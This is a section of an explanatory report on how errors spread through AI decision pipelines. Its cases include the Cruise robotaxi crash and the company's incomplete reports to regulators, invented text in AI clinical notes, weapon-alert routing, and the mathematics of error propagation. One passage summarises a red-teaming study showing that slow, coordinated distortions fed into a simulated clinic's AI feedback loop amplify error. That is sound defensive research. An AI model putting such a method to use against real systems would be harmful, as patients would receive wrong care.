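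The choice becomes easier if different actions have different lists. Calling armed police can wait for a reviewer's decision, because a mistake could kill someone. Locking an outside door is easy to undo, so staff in the building could do it on an unreviewed alert. But twelve false alerts a day across the county's 165 schools would give each school one about every two weeks, and if each one led to a full lockdown, everyone would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

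The evidence from Kenwood favours sending an unreviewed alert to several people who can decide, and to a wider group only if none of them responds within a short, fixed time. A confirmed alert should go to everyone who has to act on it. A cancellation should go to the widest group, including the dispatcher and any officers already on their way.

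## How poor records hide an error or pass it on

A decision record is the stored account of what a system sensed, recommended and did, and of who decided what and when. People who weren't present depend on it, such as a regulator reading a crash report or a doctor taking over a patient.

Even an accurate record helps only if it reaches the people who need it. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a full recording of a serious crash in San Francisco in October 2023 and still sent the federal regulator an incomplete report.

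### From the collision to the dragging

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal at 5th and Market Streets. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the robotaxi did from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

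The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, its forecasts put them on course to collide, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. It lost track of her during that impact and afterwards recognised her only intermittently. If the robotaxi had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would have narrowly avoided her. It sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

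The software braked because it treated an unidentified object in its lane as a possible person, a safer rule than the one in Uber's test car in 2018. It did not apply the same caution after the collision. It classified the impact using tracking data from just before it, when the car's body partly hid the woman from the laser scanner, and registered a side impact. Cruise's cars were programmed to pull over after a side impact, so this one started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath.

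The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but the software detected slip from a wheel spinning against her legs and stopped the car. Luu, in blog notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, adds that the software had diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. If so, it had labeled the event as a side impact followed by a sensor fault, and an engineer who read only those two labels would have had no reason to look for a person under the car. Her legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout, but the software never identified them.

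The woman survived with severe injuries. She will reportedly receive a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*).

### Who knew about the dragging, and when

The times below come from the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, and from Koopman's and Luu's accounts of it.

| Time | Event | Who could learn of the dragging from it |
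|---|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The car sends a 3-second clip of the collision, and remote staff connect within five seconds | Remote staff in Arizona, while the car is still pulling over |
| 9:32 p.m. | The car sends a 14-second video that ends before the dragging | Nobody |
| 9:49 p.m. | Cruise classes the crash as minor | Nobody |
| 10:17 p.m. | Contractors reach the scene, and one photographs a trail of blood | The contractors |
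| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise publishes a statement about the Nissan's role | Nobody |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video is ready, but the system alerts no one | Anyone who happens to look |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts that the car drove on after first stopping | 77 employees in a chat channel |
| 6:28 a.m. | The system announces the full video | Everyone in the channel |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator | Possibly nobody, because the video keeps freezing |
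| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video | NHTSA |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a crash report that omits the dragging | Nobody |

By 10:30 p.m., the car's memory, the remote centre's data and a contractor's phone all held evidence of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night.

It isn't certain how much the remote staff, who were also contractors, understood. Cruise interviewed them more than a week later. According to the interview notes, one recalled seeing the woman on the car's hood and hearing bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. The notes show only that they saw a collision and a moving car, and they may not have realised that she was underneath, though Koopman concludes that they seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. One of them later declined to speak to Quinn Emanuel, and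 the other didn't reply.

Whatever they knew did not reach the crisis team. The engineer who posted at 3:45 a.m. had worked out what happened by searching the remote centre's data himself. The photographs were also slow to arrive, because Cruise told the contractor to bring in his phone instead of posting them to the usual channel. The contractor believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The photographs entered an incident database at 2:23 a.m., and more than 100 employees used that database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but it did not record which files each of them opened.

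A notification rule delayed the full video. The system processed the video first but notified staff only after it had uploaded all the car's other data, more than four hours later.

Meanwhile, Cruise's communications staff had written a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", without knowing it was misleading. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to change the public statement. One participant told Quinn Emanuel that the leaders feared losing credibility if they edited it. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line that day, and CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published versions of it. Forbes published the first public report of the dragging on 6 October, and Cruise dropped the line a week later.

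### What Cruise told the regulators

Before the briefing, NHTSA asked in an email how the car had moved after the impact and whether its software or remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. In notes from a preparatory meeting, Cruise called the movement the "biggest issue". The team planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. At the briefing, an employee tried to play it over a poor home internet connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging.

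NHTSA's rules at the time required a written crash report within one day and another on the tenth day, with a description of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 states that both reports omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission to a paralegal who worked with little oversight. But Koopman points out that the company's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft that did not mention the dragging.

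The agency already had the video when the first report arrived, so its file contained two conflicting accounts of the crash. But people who study many crashes usually search the written descriptions, and a search for pedestrians dragged by robotaxis would have missed this one. The written record remained incomplete for a month, until the first full report, which NHTSA dates to 3 November and Koopman and Luu date to 2 November.

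California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed DMV staff on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded from the weight of the evidence that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to, and that connection problems probably disrupted playback. A forensic review could not establish which video had been on the screen. The firm didn't interview anyone from the DMV, so its conclusion depends mainly on recollections from Cruise's side.

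City transport, police and fire officials saw the same video that afternoon over a working connection, noticed the dragging and asked about it. This suggests that Cruise's approach could succeed, but only if the technology worked and the viewers were attentive. Cruise could have removed both conditions by mentioning the dragging in one sentence at each meeting.

Accounts also differ on whether Cruise offered to show the full video to the CPUC, the state commission that regulates paid rides. Cruise's staff say the commission declined the offer. A commission staff member declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had never offered them the video. Both statements could be true, because the declaration covers only that person's own communications and Cruise may have spoken to someone else. The commission received the video on 19 October, in response to a written request.

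Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. Cruise had earlier offered $75,000, and the CPUC had asked in a ruling why it shouldn't pay more. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports for the agency and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

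Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone is harder to settle. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel wrote that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

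Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The terms appear in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to hold off on the case if the company met their conditions for three years. The admission went against Cruise's interests, so it is stronger evidence than a report the company paid for, although companies sometimes accept such terms to avoid a trial. The announcement doesn't identify which employees had the intent.

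### Missing events, missing reasons and wrong entries

Sometimes nobody records the event at all. For several hours, the video available to the crisis team ended before the dragging, and no recording exists to show what the DMV saw. In most pipelines, the events most often missing from the record are those the detector failed to detect. A false weapon alert creates messages, reviews and perhaps a complaint, but if the software misses a gun, the only record may be a few hours of video that nobody has a reason to watch.

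In other cases, the record includes the decision but not the reason for it, as with Cruise's first rating of the crash as minor. The Quinn Emanuel report attributes that rating to the remote staff's description of the collision, but finds no sign that Cruise spoke to the staff that night. Koopman suggests they may have sent messages instead. A log of the Waymo assistant's "No" in Austin would also leave out the reason for the answer.

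*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection. A payment gets a risk score of 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for human review, and goes through. If it later turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs to know whether the model scored it badly or the threshold was wrong for that kind of payment, and can't find out from a log that records only "approved".

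A wrong entry is often the most harmful failure, because it looks complete and gives no one a reason to check it. Cruise answered reporters who asked what had happened, and other people then used their articles as a source. In the railway example, developers might use the picture of the tarpaulin, recorded as a person, to train the next detector to recognize people.

### Wrong entries in AI-written clinical notes

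Hospitals and doctors' practices increasingly use AI scribes, which record a consultation, turn the speech into text and use a language model to draft the clinical note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. In the signed note, a sentence that the software invented looks the same as one the doctor wrote.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured such errors in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from machine-written notes and found invented material in 1.47% of them. The omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians rated 44% of the inventions as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

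At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one invention and about an 18% chance of containing a major one, if the inventions occurred independently. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would be affected, some of them several times. The figures describe drafts before a doctor's review, and they combine 18 experimental set-ups, some of which did much better than others. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that makes this kind of software.

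Notes written by people contain errors too. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed 22,889 US patients who had read their notes. About 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those patients considered it serious. The two studies counted different things, so they can't show whether scribes make notes better or worse. A fair test would have clinicians check both kinds of note against recordings of the same consultations.

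Errors can also enter before the language model receives any text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1% of transcripts produced by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence. The recordings were not medical consultations, and newer software may do better. A language model that summarises such a transcript does not have the recording, so it may turn an invented phrase into a well-written description of a symptom.

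Checking a note against the recording would expose most invented statements, but the recording may no longer exist. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose medical scribe was based on Whisper, deleted the original audio for "data safety reasons". Deletion protects patients' privacy, and a leaked recording of a consultation could do a patient great harm. But it also leaves the doctor's memory as the only check, and a doctor who signs notes at the end of the day may have seen twenty other patients since the consultation. Keeping the audio for a limited period after the doctor signs would preserve some of the privacy benefit and give the patient time to object.

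### Where a wrong entry goes next

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her mother has diabetes, and the scribe writes that the patient has it. The doctor misses the mistake and signs the note.

The next doctor may copy the diagnosis into a new note, which is common practice. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the text in one large US health system's notes repeated earlier text about the same patient. Nearly half of the repeated text came from a different author. After a few visits, the diagnosis may appear in five notes by three doctors, and a reader could easily assume that all three had examined her and agreed. A hospital doctor might then order needless tests, or attribute her blurred vision to diabetes and overlook the true cause.

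The entry can also affect payments. In the US Medicare Advantage programme, the government pays private insurers more for members with certain recorded diagnoses, including diabetes, so an insurer could receive extra money without anyone intending fraud. An auditor who checks the claim against the signed note will find that they match, because both come from the same mistake.

A developer who trains a model on these records would count her as a diabetic. One wrong label in thousands does little damage if the errors are random. But a scribe that regularly confuses patients with their relatives would teach the model a consistent error, most often about people who discuss their family's health. Testing might not reveal this if the developer takes the test cases from the same records, because the model would be marked correct each time it repeated the scribe's mistake.

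Correcting the first note doesn't correct the copies. To correct those too, the hospital would need to know which notes, claims and datasets had used the entry. Few records contain that information, so the patient may have to report the same mistake to each organisation.

### What a record needs for reconstruction

An investigator needs enough detail to work out what each stage received, what it did and what people could have known at the time.

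| Item | Question it helps to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Did the error begin before the model? | The audio that a scribe's maker deletes |
| Model version | Did this system have a known defect? | Waymo's software before and after its school-bus fix |
| Score and threshold | Was the decision borderline? | A payment scored 0.72 against a threshold of 0.75 |
| Recipients | Who knew, and who needs the correction? | The 15 people who received the Kenwood alert |
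| Overrides, with reasons | Who changed the result, and on what evidence? | The "No" from Waymo's assistant in Austin |
| Times | What could each person have known when they acted? | Cruise's video, ready at 2:14 a.m. but announced at 6:28 |
| Corrections | Is this entry still believed to be true? | Cruise's "complete stop" line |

Records should show both when information became available and when someone opened it. Quinn Emanuel had no record of who opened what, so it could establish who had used Cruise's incident database but not who had seen the photographs. A correction should appear beside the original entry instead of replacing it. If Cruise had overwritten its first reports, nobody could later have shown what NHTSA had been able to read in October.

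Solozobov proposes a similar record with six parts:

- Decision context: the data available to the system.
- Decision logic: the rules or model version that processed the data.
- Decision boundary: the thresholds, and the links to systems that supplied the input or used the output.
- Quality indicators: signs of how reliable the decision was, such as a confidence score.
- Human override record: whether a person intervened, and on what grounds.
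- Temporal metadata: the times and order of events, with protection against tampering.

A hash chain protects records by including in each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its code changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This can reveal that somebody edited a record, but it can't show that the record was true in the first place. For example, Cruise's one-day report omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and a hash chain would have preserved the report with that omission.

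Solozobov also rated how many of the six parts different systems produce without extra equipment or software. Systems that follow fixed rules produce five, combinations of rules and machine learning produce three, and machine-learning models with human oversight produce one. Groups of AI agents that delegate tasks to one another produce none. Their logs may list every action but not why an agent had permission to take it. Asking the agents to write down their reasons only partly helps, because the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

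### Whether gaps in the evidence compound

Solozobov's most ambitious claim is that a gap in the evidence at one stage makes the record worse at each later stage. In his example, a fraud detector using outdated information gives a payment a risk score of 0.62, when current information would have produced 0.85. The score is below the review threshold, so nobody opens a case, and the stored record looks exactly like that of a harmless payment. Monitoring software may also miss the error if the overall spread of scores stays the same, and the losses grow until a customer complains or an auditor compares the records with another source.

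False alarms usually leave more evidence, because the people they affect complain or appeal. Solozobov notes that this depends on those people having somewhere to appeal. If someone loses a welfare payment through an automated decision and can't contest it, the error may leave no more trace than a missed fraud.

This is a conceptual proposal by one independent researcher, who builds on four of his own earlier papers and reports no test on a working system. He based the ratings on his own judgment, though he argues that their order would survive reasonable changes. He limits the claim about compounding to missed cases in systems that score risks. Testing it would require inserting cases with known answers at each stage and measuring how much evidence is lost.

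A later stage that works only from an earlier stage's output can't recover what the earlier stage left out, but it is less certain that the gap must grow. At Cruise, the early record was poor, then improved because the engineer had access to the remote centre's data and the car had stored a longer video. The gap closed as soon as someone consulted a source that didn't depend on the first 14 seconds. It reappeared in the report to NHTSA, for reasons unrelated to missing data.

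### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs in use. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. Most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment or policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts.

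For most systems, the Act doesn't list what each log entry must contain. Solozobov suggests that his six parts could fill this gap. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Logs for these systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Such a log would have helped in the New York and Detroit arrests, but the Act doesn't apply to American police.

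Six months may also be too short. The Kenwood students sued about a year after the alert, and a patient might discover a false diagnosis only when an insurer refuses a claim years later. Longer storage costs more and increases the damage from a leak, so a company could keep the full record of disputed or harmful events and a shorter one for the rest. That works only for events somebody has noticed. If nobody has yet questioned a missed weapon or an invented diagnosis, the company would delete the record of it on schedule with the routine entries.

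These logging duties wouldn't apply directly to a robotaxi, because the Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle regulations. A logging duty alone wouldn't have prevented Cruise's omission either, since the company had stored the full video. Prosecutors could bring their case because NHTSA also required a written description of what happened after the crash.

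## Calculating and measuring how much of an error reaches the end

With good records, or with errors planted on purpose, engineers can estimate how much of an early error survives to the end of a pipeline. The calculation starts with a single stage. It needs the share of inputs that are wrong, how often the stage makes an error when its input is wrong, and how often it makes one when its input is correct:

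P(error) = P(error given wrong input) × P(wrong input) + P(error given correct input) × P(correct input)

The part after the plus sign covers primary errors. The part before it covers every error that follows a wrong input, including some the stage would have made anyway.

### One stage with measured numbers

*CoCoReviewBench*, the benchmark for AI systems that review papers, provides measured values for every term. In its pipeline, language models sorted reviewers' criticisms of a paper by topic. When the paper's authors disputed a criticism, a later stage used the overall verdict on the paper to decide who was right. Human annotators then checked both stages and weighted each result by its number of words.

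When the sorting was correct, the later stage went wrong on 31.41% of the material. When the sorting was faulty, it went wrong on 47.45%, a penalty of 16 percentage points. The sorting was faulty for 10.99% of the material, so the formula gives:

(0.4745 × 0.1099) + (0.3141 × 0.8901) ≈ 5.2% + 28.0% = 33.2%

Only 5.2 of those 33.2 points followed faulty sorting, and perfect sorting would presumably have lowered the error rate by just 1.8 points, to 31.4%.

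The sorting errors may have caused less than the full 16-point penalty. The later decisions were all correct on 48% of the papers and all wrong on 18%, so the errors clustered in certain papers. An ambiguous criticism can lead to errors at both stages without the first error causing the second.

The annotators may also have made mistakes. They agreed with the later stage on 79.76% of the material from accepted papers but on 50.03% of the material from rejected ones. The researchers think annotators tended to side with the reviewers when the overall verdict was negative, which would mean that some of the recorded errors were correct decisions.

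*CoCoReviewBench* also tested a longer path, in which one stage grouped similar criticisms and a later stage settled disagreements between reviewers. Only two entries on that path had a faulty input, too few to estimate a penalty.

### From one stage to a chain

In a chain, one stage's error rate becomes the next stage's share of wrong inputs. If *a* is the chance of an error given a wrong input and *b* is the chance given a correct one, the formula becomes:

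next error rate = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × previous error rate

The difference *a* − *b* is the proportion of the previous stage's error rate that carries over to the next. In the paper-review pipeline it was 0.16, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the sorting error rate would add 1.6 points to the later stage's error rate. Another stage of the same kind would reduce that effect to about 0.3 points, but it would also add its own errors.

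Suppose that three stages each make an error on 10% of correct inputs and fix half of the incorrect ones. The error rate is 10% after one stage, 14% after two and 15.6% after three. Adding more such stages would never raise it above 16.7%, because the corrections would eventually balance the new errors.

A common shortcut is to multiply the stages' accuracies. For three stages that are each 90% accurate, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, while the chain formula gives 84.4%. The product is the chance that no stage makes an error, which equals the final accuracy only if later stages never correct earlier errors.

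The shortcut also gives the wrong answer when the stages fail on the same cases. In Rahman's experiment with consumer complaints, the decision, audit and escalation stages succeeded on 51%, 52% and 42% of cases with undamaged evidence. Multiplying those figures predicts that 11% of cases would get through all three stages, but 17 of the 60 cases (28%) did. Nearly all the failures were badly formatted outputs, and they clustered on the same cases.

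Multiplying the stages' accuracies can also overestimate the pipeline's accuracy. If a vendor measured each stage on clean inputs, the result leaves out the extra errors that bad inputs cause. But if engineers measured a stage inside the running pipeline, its accuracy already includes the effect of upstream errors, so multiplying counts them twice.

### From false alerts to police calls

The school district in the base-rate example received 9 correct weapon alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose its reviewers confirm 8 of the 9 correct alerts and cancel 98% of the false ones. Suppose also that every confirmed alert leads to a police call, and that 1% of the cancelled alerts do too because somebody misses the cancellation, as happened at Kenwood.

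These probabilities fit into two tables, one for each stage. Each table, called a transition matrix, has a row for each possible input and a column for each possible output.

| Review | Confirmed | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | 89% | 11% |
| False alert | 2% | 98% |

| Routing | Police called | Police not called |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed alert | 100% | 0% |
| Cancelled alert | 1% | 99% |

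Multiplying the two matrices means following every route from an alert to an outcome, multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding up the results. A false alert can lead to a police call through a wrong confirmation or through a cancellation that someone misses:

(0.02 × 1.00) + (0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0298

The 1,000 false alerts therefore lead to 29.8 false police calls. Of these calls, 20 come from alerts that reviewers confirmed and 9.8 from alerts that they cancelled, so the routing errors increase the number of false calls by about half.

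If the district's record counts only confirmed alerts, it misses a third of the false calls and makes the system look more reliable than it is. In the record, 8 of 28 police calls (29%) concerned a real weapon. The true figure is 8 of about 38 (21%).

The same record could lead the district to spend its money on the wrong fix. Training reviewers to cancel 99% of false alerts instead of 98% would reduce the false calls to 19.9, and making sure that nobody acts on a cancelled alert would reduce them almost as much, to 20. But only the training would improve the recorded figure. Even perfect reviewers would leave 10 false calls, because 1% of the 1,000 cancelled alerts would still reach the police.

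A larger matrix can have separate rows for false alarms, misses and late alerts, so that the calculation can include stages that turn one kind of error into another.

Multiplying matrices works only if the next stage treats all cases in the same row alike. It may not treat all cancelled alerts alike. When an object looks very much like a gun, the alert is harder for reviewers to cancel, and a principal who misses the cancellation is also more likely to call the police. Separate rows for convincing and unconvincing pictures would help, but the district would need enough data to fill them.

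### Checks that fail for the same reason

Two reviewers can fail for the same reason, as two cameras can in heavy rain. Suppose that two people check each alert separately, that each fails to cancel 10% of the false ones, and that 30% of each person's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a blurred picture. Both people therefore fail on 3% of false alerts (30% of 10%) because of the shared cause. Each person also fails on another 7% for separate reasons, and those failures coincide on about 0.5% of false alerts (7% of 7%). In total, both checks fail on about 3.5% of false alerts, so about 35 out of 1,000 get through, compared with 10 if the failures were independent.

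| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checks both fail | Three checks all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the common cause makes all three reviewers fail. With a common share of 30%, hiring a third reviewer lowers the failure rate only from 3.5% to 3.0%. Reducing the common share to 10% lowers the rate to 1.8% with only two reviewers. The district might reduce the share by showing the second reviewer footage from a different camera.

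The common share is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. If the district planted 200 alerts it knew to be false, it could expect about 2 joint failures with independent reviewers and about 7 with a common share of 30%. Random variation could easily hide that difference, so a reliable estimate would take many more planted alerts. Those alerts would also need to cover the conditions that cause joint failures, such as rain and poor light.

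### Errors planted in a simulated car

Fault injection directly measures how often a stage goes wrong on a wrong input (*a*), because the tester knows which inputs are wrong. It doesn't measure how often wrong inputs occur in practice, so estimating the pipeline's overall error rate also requires data from normal use.

Pan and colleagues built an error injector for a driving simulator. It can intercept messages between the car's components and degrade them before they arrive, for example by adding noise to a camera picture. In their main test, they put errors into a camera-based detector and a laser-based detector, then recorded how often the next stage failed to locate objects on the road.

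They based the injection probabilities on published tests of detectors in bad weather:

| Simulated weather | Camera detector | Laser detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% |
| Snow | 40% | 25% |
| Rain | 55% | 50% |
| Fog | 60% | 60% |

The researchers ran each of the seven scenarios 30 times. Each run lasted 200 seconds, with 20 samples a second. The weather stayed the same in four scenarios, while snow, rain or fog came and went in the other three.

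Weather is a common cause of errors in both detectors, so Pan and colleagues treat those errors as independent only within the same weather. If a car spent equal time in all four weather conditions, both detectors would err at once 18.4% of the time. Multiplying their average error rates would underestimate this as 13.1%.

### Separating primary from propagated errors

The researchers' model splits a component's error rate into a constant part and a part that depends on recent upstream errors. In the form they used to test it on artificial data, the rate at any moment is:

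error rate = λ₀ + the sum, over all earlier upstream errors, of *αβ*e^(−*βt*)

Here λ₀ is the rate of primary errors and *t* is the time since each upstream error. An upstream error raises the downstream error rate at once, and the effect then fades at a speed set by *β*. On average, one upstream error triggers *α* downstream errors. Each pair of connected components has its own *α* and *β*.

In the artificial data, two upstream components each produced 0.2 errors per unit of time. The researchers set λ₀ to 0.5 and both *α* and *β* to 0.3. The average downstream rate is then 0.5 + (2 × 0.2 × 0.3), or 0.62, so about a fifth of the downstream errors are propagated.

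Errors in a log aren't labeled as primary or propagated, so the researchers estimate the labels and the model's values together, using expectation-maximization. The method starts with a guess at the values. For each downstream error, it calculates the probability that the error was primary and the probability that each earlier upstream error triggered it. It uses those probabilities as fractional counts to improve the values, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

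Suppose a downstream error occurs one unit of time after the only upstream error. With the values above, the primary part of the rate is 0.5 and the propagated part is about 0.067, so the error has an 88% chance of being primary, even though it came soon after an upstream one. The method can estimate the overall split from thousands of errors, but it often can't determine where a particular error began.

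Comparing every error with all earlier upstream errors becomes slow, because doubling the length of the log roughly quadruples the work. Pan and colleagues therefore cut the log into windows and look for causes only within the same window. They tested this on artificial logs of 5,000 time units:

| Method | Average estimate of *α* (true value 0.3) | Average estimate of λ₀ (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
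| Whole log | about 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 100 windows | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 500 windows | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Splitting the log into 100 windows saved a lot of time and reduced accuracy only slightly. Splitting it into 500 separated too many errors from their causes, so the method counted some propagated errors as primary. An analyst who splits a log too finely will therefore underestimate propagation.

For the simulated car, the researchers fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each scenario and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. They compared it with three standard reliability models that ignore propagation. All four did about equally well in steady weather, but the new model's predictions were clearly better when bad weather came and went.

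The setup of that comparison somewhat favoured the new model. In the changing scenarios, the researchers injected errors from 50 to 100 seconds and again from 150 to 200, so the predictions covered bad weather that had already begun. A model that responds to recent upstream errors has an advantage there over one that fits a smooth trend to the whole run.

Accurate predictions also don't prove that the model separates primary from propagated errors correctly, because it assumes a constant rate of primary errors. If fog directly made the locating stage less accurate, the model could attribute those extra errors to the detectors. The researchers recovered the right values from artificial data, but they had generated that data from the same model, so the test shows only that the fitting method works when the model is correct. They name real driving data as the next step.

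### Damaged evidence that nobody restores

In the simulated car, new pictures and scans keep replacing the old ones. The stages in Rahman's experiment received no new evidence, so damaged evidence stayed damaged to the end.

Success fell from about half of the cases to zero for every kind of damage at every stage. Six of the 141 well-formed audit outputs carried a marker for false assurance, even though all of them reported the damage.

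The scoring partly explains the zeros. An output counted as a success only if it had the correct format and the model's own answer gave a positive judgement of validity. A stage that rightly refused to rely on damaged evidence could therefore count as a failure. An office handling real complaints might welcome that refusal, especially if it led someone to ask for the missing document. Rahman did not test whether searching for more evidence or using a human reviewer would have rescued the cases.

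The experiment's overall failure rate does not measure the effect of damaged evidence. By Rahman's criteria, 223 of 240 passes through the pipeline failed (93%), including 43 of the 60 passes with undamaged evidence.

### Errors that return to the start

If each output in a chain is either right or wrong, the chain can't make an early error more likely as it passes along. One wrong input leads to at most one wrong output, so *a* − *b* can't exceed 1. Errors can grow only by becoming larger or more numerous, and a feedback loop can cause both by returning a stage's output to an earlier stage.

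*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a simulation of such a loop in a doctors' practice. Five AI tools handle administrative work such as scheduling, clinical notes, billing codes and referrals for 1,000 artificial patients. The simulation takes its error rates from published studies, including 28% for judging how urgently patients need care. It ran 100 times for each set-up.

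The preprint measures error growth with an amplification factor. A factor of 1 means the total error equals the sum of the tools' errors, and a higher factor means it exceeds that sum.

| Set-up | Amplification factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and billing codes only | 0.503 | 0.458 to 0.540 |
| Five tools, no loop | 1.009 | 0.925 to 1.099 |
| Five tools, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032 to 2.486 |

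With two tools, about half of the combined error cancelled out. Five tools without a loop produced roughly the sum of their errors, and adding the loop more than doubled that total. The preprint set 1.2 in advance as the threshold for clinical importance. About 61% of the harm in the full pipeline affected patients' care, mostly through missed treatment or other missed interventions.

A simple calculation shows why a loop has this effect. Suppose each round adds 1 unit of error and a fixed proportion of the accumulated error survives into the next round. After 100 rounds, the total is about 2 units if half survives each time, about 10 if 90% does, and 100 if all of it does. If all of it survives and also grows by 2% a round, the total is about 312. Small changes in how much the loop corrects can matter far more than the size of each new error.

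*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a follow-up preprint, tested this with deliberate attacks on the same simulated practice. An attack that introduced a 1% distortion over 100 rounds produced a total error of 2.94, compared with 0.31 from ordinary drift. A single 10% distortion without the loop produced an error of 0.39, which the preprint describes as indistinguishable from noise in practice. Attacking the notes and billing codes together caused 1.55 times as much error as attacking one tool. Errors from those two tools had partly cancelled in the earlier simulation, so an attacker who coordinates them may be able to remove some of that protection.

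Both preprints use the same simulation, so the follow-up doesn't independently confirm the original result. The ranges in the table reflect variation between runs, not the possibility that the designers made the loop stronger or weaker than it would be in a real practice. Only the slow attack exceeded the 1.2 threshold among those tested in the follow-up, which is a reason not to treat every loop as dangerous.

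### When errors grow and when they fade

An error is less likely to reach the end when a later stage has information that the error did not affect. In the paper-review pipeline, a badly sorted criticism still came with the author's reply and the overall verdict, so the later stage could often reach the right decision anyway. In Rahman's pipeline, no stage had the missing evidence, so the audit stage could report the gap but not fill it.

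The simulated car is weaker evidence on this point than it seems, because Pan and colleagues assume that the effect of an upstream error fades as fresh sensor data soon replaces the old. This assumption is reasonable for a blurred frame, but not for a sensor with a constant bias, such as a pulse oximeter.

Errors also shrink when they point in different directions, as the clinic's notes and billing errors partly did, and add up when they point the same way. A loop can make them grow if it returns more error in each round than the stages remove. The evidence for growth comes only from simulations, while the paper-review figures come from a pipeline that researchers used. But that pipeline had no loop, so its small propagation effect is no reason to expect a small one in a clinic whose referrals affect next month's appointments.

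These results affect how long a test should run. One pass per planted error is enough to measure a straight chain. In the simulated practice, a single pass would have shown almost nothing wrong, because the damage came from a 1% distortion that went round the loop a hundred times.

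## Tracing a failure back to where it began

Researchers who plant an error can follow it forward from a known starting point, but investigators have to work backwards from an outcome, such as a student in handcuffs or a wrong diagnosis in a patient's file, to the stage where the failure began.

Engineers designed most of the methods for this to find weaknesses before an accident, but investigators can use the same diagrams afterwards.

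| Method | What the analyst puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted outcome | The combinations of events that are enough to cause it |
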